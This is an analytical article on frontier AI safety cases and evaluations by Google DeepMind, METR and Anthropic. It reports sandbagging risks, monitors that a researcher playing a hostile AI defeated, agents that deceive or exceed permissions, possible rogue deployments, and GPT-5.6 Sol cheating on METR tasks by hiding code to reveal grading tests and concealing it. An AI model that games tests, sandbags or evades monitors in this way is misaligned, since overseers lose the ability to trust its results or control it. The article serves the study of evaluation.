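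The evidence moderately supports claims about how the model did on the tests, but it only weakly supports the claims Google DeepMind needs for its safety case, which are about what the model could do when deployed.

Overlap between tests is one reason for the low grades. Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise that it must edit a configuration file, and the reviewers estimated that the set contains about three distinct tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time and a model with it fails 50% of the time. Each failure is then 1.9 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.5) if the model lacks situational awareness. Eleven independent failures would favour that conclusion by about 1,200 to 1, but three would favour it by only about 7 to 1.

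A model could also fail the awareness tests for other reasons, such as giving up too early or using its tools badly. The reviewers considered only two of the stealth tests really informative. Two others counted slightly against the claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time, although the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth.

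The reviewers also objected to the structure of premise 5, because the guidance they followed discourages arguments in which either of two claims is enough. They recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, which would be safer, though the original structure is also logical. Someone who is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth, and independently 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, can be 96% sure that it lacks at least one. But the two judgements here are not independent, because both depend on the same kind of test, and a model that sandbagged on one set of tests could do the same on the other.

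### Three counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases because a list of defeaters shows where an argument is weak, but not how much its weaknesses matter together. A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

In the first counter-case, the reviewers argue that test results of this kind cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. They give six reasons and think any one of them would suffice if it were strong enough. The most serious is that the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately hiding what it can do. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but took no steps to rule it out. Tests of situational awareness are especially vulnerable to sandbagging, because a model that has this ability may recognise that it is being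 tested.

The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a probability of failure of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this just by observing a system's behaviour. Under the rule of dividing three by the number of attempts, demonstrating it would take about three billion trials without a failure. This standard suits a machine that breaks down at random better than it suits a missing skill. Someone who has never learned Chinese won't translate a Chinese novel by luck once in a billion attempts. But to treat Gemini's failures on the tests in the same way, Google DeepMind would need evidence beyond the tests themselves that the skill is absent.

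The second counter-case, about human oversight, expands on the doubts about premises 1 and 2. People who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much and start ignoring frequent alarms, and a model may produce more work than they can read. If a company also uses AI to write its monitoring software and tests, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight of later models, and premise 2 would become less true over time.

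**Product assurance.** In the third counter-case, the reviewers argue that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it. They ask how Google DeepMind controls updates after testing, protects its test software from tampering, and ensures that someone has the authority to stop a release. This counter-case is the least informative about the argument itself, because it would apply to almost any developer that published only test results. Google DeepMind may have all these controls but not have described them in a research paper.

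### Research paper or deployment decision

The reviewers acknowledge that they judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. If it was only research, parts of the review are too harsh. Few researchers would include a full register of hazards or an account of their employer's safety culture in a paper that introduces a set of tests. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also described its misalignment levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and gave them no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

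But Google has used the argument to reassure people about models it released. It cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, Google replied that this was "very unlikely to cause severe real world harm" because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google was using the paper's reasoning to set aside a worrying finding about a real product, so it needs better evidence for the premises than a research paper would, particularly for the ones about oversight.

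Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro has another gap. Google repeats in the report that a model needs top human-level stealth to cause severe harm, but the level Google was assessing requires only the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". A model far less stealthy than the best humans could do that, so Google needs a separate reason to think that a model which fails hard stealth tests would also fail to evade basic oversight.

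The distinction between research and policy has since become harder to maintain, because a verdict that a model lacks stealth and situational awareness now has formal consequences. On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google DeepMind made these abilities one of its new tracked levels and kept the wording about basic oversight. If a model reaches the level, the company will periodically assess the misalignment risk, including the risk from its own high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards if necessary.

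### Trying to reuse the safety case

In August 2026 some of the same people tried to build on Google DeepMind's argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They mainly wanted to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand the risks they accept. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. Four people spent 12 weeks playing safety experts and managers.

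Engineers often start from the safety case for a component and add whatever their own product needs. RobotCorp's team tried this and ran into three problems. Google DeepMind's argument assumed oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The argument also ruled out only severe harm, which the reviewers had put at $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to avoid any death and any loss above $10 million. Finally, many of the defeaters remained unresolved.

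Barrett and colleagues conclude that the "inability" case was arguably a control case, because it relied on oversight. This is largely right. The stealth and awareness tests measure what the model can do, but under premises 1 and 2, how stealthy it must be depends on the oversight in place. The same model might already be stealthy enough if oversight were weaker.

RobotCorp's team withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because nobody had quantified it and so no measurement could count for or against it. They replaced it with the testable claim that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a specified share of deliberately planted harmful changes without raising too many false alarms.

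The checks don't require a human reviewer to outwit the agent. Every change must correspond to an approved request, and several different tools examine each change in an environment that the agent can't alter. Other software searches the agent's whole history of changes for attacks spread across several of them. Two people review any change that affects safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation. Physical limits on the robots protect against harmful code that still gets through.

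With these safeguards in the plan, the inability branch contributed little. Barrett and colleagues kept it as extra support but saw "a strong case for removing" it, and they expect to drop it from the next version. Many doubts that would defeat an inability argument on its own, such as the narrowness of the awareness tests, matter much less when safety doesn't depend on the model's inability.

This is a good reason to prefer safeguards in RobotCorp's position, but it isn't evidence that these safeguards would work. The team had not yet gathered any evidence on the new controls. It aimed for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months and split that figure among the possible causes, but it never explained where the target came from. It also found no established practice for judging software that looks for attacks spread over many changes. By the end, RobotCorp's managers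 were deciding whether to pay for more work on the controls, rather than whether to deploy the agent. The study isn't independent confirmation of the review, since Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both.

Google DeepMind says it is deploying monitors for Gemini 4 Argon that follow the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary.

Even RobotCorp's safeguards depend on a claim of inability. The plan assumes an agent that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer but can't tamper with the environment where the tools check its work. If it could, it might switch off the tools or falsify their results, and then a high detection rate on planted changes would offer little protection. RobotCorp can drop the claim that the agent lacks stealth, but it still has to show that the agent can't break into that environment.

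## METR's assessments of autonomous capability

METR, a nonprofit that began inside the Alignment Research Center and helped test GPT-4 in 2023, publishes its own arguments about what AI models cannot do. It focuses on what models could do without human direction. Many of its arguments have relied on the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

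### How to measure a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people, by timing contractors on most of the tasks and estimating the rest. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, it used 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety came from HCAST, which covers software engineering, cybersecurity, AI research and general reasoning. The others were the research tasks in RE-Bench and a set of much shorter tasks used mainly to measure models from before 2023.

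The model then attempts every task, and METR compares its success rate with the time the tasks take people. Success falls as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, which drops smoothly from 100% towards zero. One way to write it is:

*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, the level at which METR measures the time horizon.

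For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% point was 2 hours 42 minutes and the 80% point was about 30 minutes, which makes *k* about 0.8. The curve then implies that the model would fail about one in eleven tasks that take a person ten minutes, and complete about one in six that take a person 20 hours. A model can therefore complete some tasks that are longer than its time horizon. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work, and the model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person three hours.

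The estimate is also imprecise. METR's 95% range for the 50% point ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects every model in a similar way, so METR can compare two models more reliably than it can measure either one alone.

### The argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two methods that METR first used in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer, and it used automated monitoring to check the model's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR used both methods again three months later to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

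METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could soon contribute to an AI takeover, in which AI systems would disempower governments and perhaps kill large numbers of people. It looked for two precursors:

- **AI R&D automation:** AI makes researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion.
- **Rogue replication:** an AI system can acquire the resources it needs to run independently of people, hold on to them and evade shutdown.

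Both dangers could arise inside OpenAI before it released anything. METR therefore tried to put an upper limit on what the company might develop over the next six months, as well as on the model it had tested. Its argument goes like this:

1. AI takeover is unlikely unless an AI system has the ability for at least one of the two precursors. (stated)
2. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes. (stated)
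3. METR has not underestimated it by enough to matter. (stated)
4. If the trend holds, no OpenAI model will have a time horizon above about 20 hours in the next six months. (stated)
5. A model below 20 hours is unlikely to have the ability for either precursor. (stated)
6. Therefore, if the trend holds, the risk of takeover from OpenAI's models in that period is very low. (stated)

METR states every step of this argument, whereas readers must supply at least one step in the arguments behind OpenAI's own ratings. METR also notes an exception to premise 1, that an AI system without either ability might sabotage safety work inside a company. It considered covering sabotage in its GPT-5 assessment but left it out this time because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation from the developer.

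### Why 20 hours

METR's forecast serves the same purpose as Google's rule for models between tests, but METR published its figures and an expiry date. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then projected each combination forward. It started the projections 60 days in the past in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took as the worst case the time horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

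That is a demanding assumption. In its original research on time horizons, METR had found that they doubled every seven months over the long term and every four months more recently. A time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow in six months to about five hours at the slower rate, or about seven and a half hours at the faster one. METR raised its ceiling further, to 20 hours, because it believed that most extrapolations would stay below that figure.

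METR used reliability to connect the 20-hour ceiling with the precursors. Checking, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time engineers would need to write it themselves, at least in some areas. If so, engineers who check everything can't become ten times as fast, even if AI writes the code instantly. A tenfold acceleration would need agents that people could leave almost unsupervised. METR expected the 80% time horizon to be about four times shorter than the 50% one, so even an agent at the 20-hour ceiling would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. An agent replicating itself would need to be even more reliable, because fraud teams and the police would be trying to stop it.

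METR also thought its tests overstated what agents could do in practice. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

### What METR took on trust

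METR could not observe how OpenAI had trained the model or what tools its staff used, so it asked. It published a summary of the answers:

| METR assumed that | OpenAI told METR that |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide information or mislead testers | It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities matched the growth in training compute, and its reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR would expect |
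| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | It knew of nothing that contradicted the main results, and had shared any tools or methods known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security | It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people oversaw any security-critical functions the model could use |
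| The 20-hour ceiling was reasonable | It gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the ceiling |

METR did not verify any of these answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true. They are still useful because only OpenAI could know whether its staff had a tool that made the model far more capable, and an outside tester who didn't ask might miss it. Publishing the answers also gives OpenAI a reason to be careful, because a former employee or a leak could show that one was false.

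The last row helps readers least. METR chose the 60-day offset before OpenAI shared anything about it, and says the confidential information later let it settle on 20 hours with more confidence. Readers can't tell whether that information was about OpenAI's plans, its unreleased models or something else, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as OpenAI's honesty.

### Checks on the measurement

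METR checked whether it had badly underestimated the model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried other scaffolding. The time horizon fell below an hour with OpenAI's Codex software, probably because Codex suits a different way of working. METR couldn't run the alternatives on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

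Some of the model's failures were due to flaws in the tasks. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's estimate rose by the same proportion, about 28%, which suggests that the flawed tasks had not obscured an unusual improvement.

The scoring of cheating affected the time horizon more. A monitor built on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14, which METR scored as failures. If METR had counted those 14 as successes, the time horizon would have been about 3 hours 50 minutes. If it had also removed the seven tasks, the time horizon would have been 5 hours 15 minutes, with a range from 2 to 17.4 hours.

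METR wrote that this last estimate "still seems far from concerning". That is true of the model it tested, but less clearly of the forecast. The worst case for April 2026 was about five times the measured time horizon, so starting from 5 hours 15 minutes would give about 26 hours, well above the ceiling. This calculation is rough, because scoring other models the same way would also change the trend, and few people would count cheating as real ability. But METR didn't publish a forecast from the higher starting point, so readers can't tell whether premise 4 holds under the least favourable scoring.

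METR's evidence against sandbagging was thinner. It could read the model's reasoning in 81 transcripts. Thirty came from scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful and 20 from tests of how it would plan to subvert people. Only 31 came from RE-Bench, where underperformance would have lowered the time horizon, and 11 of those were from an earlier version of the model. The monitor flagged seven runs, all false alarms. It had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. METR believed the model could probably tell when METR was testing it, and admitted it was "not as confident as we'd like to be".

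The best reason to believe the measurement was that it agreed with the other evidence. Other benchmarks showed a similar small improvement over GPT-5, OpenAI expected one given how much compute it had used, and the model failed all ten attempts (six of them by an earlier version) at two programming projects that would take a person more than 20 hours. A sandbagging model would have had to underperform consistently across many tests run by different people.

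### The weakest premise

The most obviously uncertain assumption is that the trend will hold. METR included it as a condition in its conclusion, so quoting only "very low" risk leaves that condition out. METR noted that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing could break the trend, but did not estimate how likely either was.

Premise 5 is weaker because METR asserts it outright on limited evidence. METR chose 20 hours because its forecasts stopped there, and never identified the time horizon at which either precursor would become likely. It inferred the gap between tests and real work mostly from older agents, and newer agents might narrow it. The time horizon also describes a typical attempt rather than the best of many.

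Some later evidence supports the premise. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that early-2026 AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable at the median. That is well below ten times, and people in the earlier trial had overestimated the benefit. But few of those surveyed are likely to do AI research with the most advanced internal models, which is the case METR was worried about.

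### What later models scored

METR has since revised its task suite. Using the new version, Time Horizon 1.1, it estimates GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 3 hours 57 minutes, roughly 40% longer than before. If the change affected longer time horizons in the same proportion, the worst case for April 2026 would be about 19 hours on the new scale.

| Model | Developer | Released | Time horizon on the new suite |
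|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6.6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6.5 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Spring 2026 | 5.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The forecast held by a wide margin for the OpenAI models in the table. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 would have reached about 13 hours if METR had counted cheating as success. That is still below the worst case on either scale. But METR's forecast covered everything OpenAI might develop, so measurements of released models can't fully confirm it.

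METR's forecast covered only OpenAI, and the choice of company mattered a great deal. The Decoder reports a time horizon for Anthropic's Mythos Preview that is higher than the forecast's original worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes and may or may not exceed the adjusted one. Anthropic had also started ahead, with a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The Mythos Preview figure doesn't refute the forecast, but the forecast gave readers no basis for reassurance about AI in general.

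A successful forecast of this kind is also limited evidence about safety, because it supports premise 4 and not the weakest premise, which concerns what a model with a 20-hour time horizon could do.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of the measure

By June 2026 METR could no longer make the same argument. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task the model hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

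| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with ability it hasn't shown. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most at this level. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

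The choice had changed the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about an hour, but it changed the estimate for Sol more than twentyfold, and METR considered none of the three figures robust. Even the usual method gave a range extending well past 20 hours, so METR couldn't have reused that ceiling.

METR still reached a verdict. It didn't believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The argument now had a different shape:

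1. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggest that Sol is not significantly beyond the best existing models. (stated)
2. None of those models can fully automate AI research. (implied)
3. Therefore, Sol can't either. (stated)

Premise 1 relies on the trend, which is a serious weakness. In November METR had measured a model to see whether it fitted the trend, and a surprising result could have shown that the trend was breaking. Here METR used the trend to help decide how capable the model was. This kind of argument will tend to place every new model on the trend, including one that has departed from it. The other benchmarks provide some protection, but OpenAI chose which scores to share.

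Premise 2 requires an upper limit on some other model's capabilities. Seventeen days earlier, METR had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with them. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on a small amount of information from Anthropic that suggested the model was roughly on trend.

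Both verdicts were probably true. A model that could completely replace AI researchers would leave obvious signs, such as companies finishing research with almost no human involvement, and METR knew of nothing like that. But this inference is based on how models perform in use, and the time horizon adds little support for it.

Sol cheated and concealed what it had done, but did so fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents of this kind, which OpenAI reported to METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Visible faults would also become rarer if the developer had really fixed the problem. METR thought it was impossible to tell which had happened from an ordinary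 test before release, and that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried an assessment with more access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared with METR their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies at a particular time, whether or not they were about to release anything.

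The report asks whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This comes closer to the sabotage that METR had left out of its November report than to either of the two precursors. METR sorted its evidence in the manner of a criminal investigation:

- **Means:** agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
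- **Motive:** agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or to seem to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.
- **Opportunity:** the companies' monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and METR found ways to disable or fool them.

The evidence on monitors came partly from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the researcher defeated existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost at once. Since the best models still needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, METR concluded that they would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

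METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. For example, they couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

The second half of that finding is an inability argument, and like Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, it depends on what people do. An agent that can't withstand an investigation might still go unnoticed if nobody investigates. METR's evidence on monitors, which bears on whether a company would notice such an agent, is mixed. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the finding could soon be out of date.

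The report is consistent with the November forecast. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successors fell within the six months that the forecast covered, and nothing METR found suggests that they could survive independently of people. But the earlier argument had set aside the danger that METR now considered plausible, so a reader who treated the two precursors as a complete list would have missed it.

### From ability to effect

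METR also addresses a different question in its more recent evaluations of single models. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed two claims: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. These claims bear more directly on the danger than a time horizon does. The second claim is about the past, so people can in principle check it by observation. But a company can't settle the first by showing that the second is false, since the new model may be the first to cause such an acceleration.

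METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks. One was a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The speedrun has no maximum score, so models can't saturate it as they had saturated METR's fixed tasks. Another task tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

METR (2026) had already used the speedrun to illustrate the expenditure horizon, a possible successor to the time horizon. The method is to plot how much people and agents each achieve for a given amount spent on wages, tokens and computing for experiments, and find the budget above which people achieve more. If agents achieved more than people with any budget up to $10,000 and less with any larger one, their expenditure horizon would be $10,000. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.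 Unlike a time horizon, this measure accounts for costs, but a result for one competition may not carry over to the rest of AI research.

As tests have become less informative, METR has relied more on developers. METR (2026) acknowledges that its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's effect on research. METR's own tests only complemented that material. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, the roles were nearly reversed, as METR did the measuring and OpenAI's statements supported the interpretation.

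METR said its work on Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model was far from replacing its researchers and showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". The word "consistent" is accurate but weak, and someone who reads only Anthropic's summary might think an outsider had checked the threshold.

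METR's verdicts have also become less confident. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, METR (2026) was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It found the model substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Eleven days later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

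METR now proposes that developers let it investigate three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what internal incidents reveal about a company's models, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems.
- **Control:** whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm.
- **AI R&D acceleration:** how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

None of the three is meant to show that a model lacks an ability. Even the last concerns AI's effect on a company's progress, which could be large even if no single model can do a researcher's whole job. The proposal would avoid the weakest step in METR's November argument, the inference from a score on set tasks to an effect in the world, but outsiders would have to rely on evidence that only the company and its assessors can see.

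In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing companies is premature because they don't make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report shows that such claims are possible, since anyone can compare its figure of 13 hours 25 minutes with later results. A finding that research has not accelerated "dramatically" is much harder to check unless METR and the developer agree in advance on what the word means.

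### Terms of access

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. It has tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without their developers' involvement, but for unreleased models it needs permission. The conditions have varied:

| Assessment | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
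| Frontier Risk Report | Companies could redact their own unpublished information and withdraw silently before approving its use, but had no right to approve the public report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, and METR signed off on the final text |

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was reviewing the reports for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on unpublished information, so METR warned readers not to treat either report as robust formal oversight.

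Limited time also constrained the assessment. METR first got access to a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and METR had to collect its main results again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

METR sent the companies a draft of the Frontier Risk Report a week before publication as a courtesy. It admits that its need for good relationships with them affected its decisions, including how hard it argued against redactions. A commenter under METR's summary concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

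Conditions like these make a reassuring report weaker evidence, though they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong. If a company can withdraw from an assessment without anyone knowing, the published assessments may be the ones that went well. When a report doesn't mention a subject, that is also only weak evidence that METR found nothing there.

The balance between METR and Anthropic may be shifting. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic had also signed an accord at the White House in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so it now has its own reason to want METR's cooperation. Earlier arrangements continued for a while, and Anthropic could still veto the review that became Jurkovic, Hua and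 Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions.

Greater access has not made METR's reasoning easier for outsiders to check. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

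## Anthropic's verdicts on automated AI research

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic kept concluding that its models fell below its threshold for automated AI research, but its reasons changed. It first relied on test scores, then on a survey of its own staff, and finally on daily experience and measurements of how fast its research was moving.

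Test scores once gave Anthropic good reason to say that a model could not do a researcher's job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored less than half the cut-off on long software problems. By November 2025 that reason was disappearing. Anthropic reported in a new system card that all its tests of AI research were close to saturation, and that staff who used the new model heavily reported a median doubling of their productivity. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the user wunan on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the staff reports were inflated, but thought Anthropic had very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research.

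### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models. The danger it addresses is that AI could take over research in a sensitive field, such as weapons or AI itself, and move it forward faster than governments and companies could handle. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. (stated)
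2. A model that can't do this is not close to fully automating AI research. (implied)
3. AI research is an "early proxy" for research in other fields, so a model that can't automate it can't automate them either. (partly stated)
4. Automated research is dangerous only when AI does all of it. (implied)
5. Therefore, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low. (stated)

Premise 1 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic also monitored its own research for signs of acceleration, but published only a summary.

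### METR's grades

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the argument. METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its review of the case for Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

METR picked out five claims and judged each on three scales. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim, and adequacy of information concerns whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. Agreement is METR's own opinion of the claim, based on evidence from any source.

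| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to full automation of research in key fields, with AI research as the early proxy | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
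| The risk would be just as low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident that Opus 4.6 lacks the capability, its risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR was uncertain whether the model's inability was enough to make the risk low, but it agreed for other reasons that the risk was very low.

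METR used the grade "significant issues" for an argument it considered "inadequate to establish" its conclusion because it reserves its worst grade, "critical", for problems severe enough to make it disagree with the conclusion. Since METR had learned from other sources that the conclusion was probably true, no problem could earn that grade. METR says that without those sources it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some problems critical if the answers had not satisfied it. The scale for rigour therefore partly measures whether the verdict is true. Someone who only wants to know whether the published argument works will learn more from METR's text than from its grades.

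### The staff survey

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered respondents who put the chance at 1% as well as those who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had thought it was 45%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody expected the model to meet the threshold, although a 45% chance is far from a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

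Five of the 16 respondents first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may be true, but nobody asked the other eleven whether they had been too dismissive, so the follow-ups could only lower the result. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone and treated the follow-ups as a minor problem.

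One of the five never directly changed their answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not directly answer.

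METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage low answers. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the next safety level out or in, and the table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR's doubts about whether staff can judge such things are harder to assess. It cited its own trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Those developers overestimated AI, and if Anthropic's staff did too, a low answer from them would be more reassuring. METR's stronger point is that to answer the question, staff had to predict what a new model could do with tools that nobody had built yet, and some may not have used the model for long.

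### Two steps without support

Anthropic gave no argument for calling AI research an early proxy. METR thought the claim was probably correct but wanted evidence, such as comparisons of AI with human experts in several fields or accounts from experts who had tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the question because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

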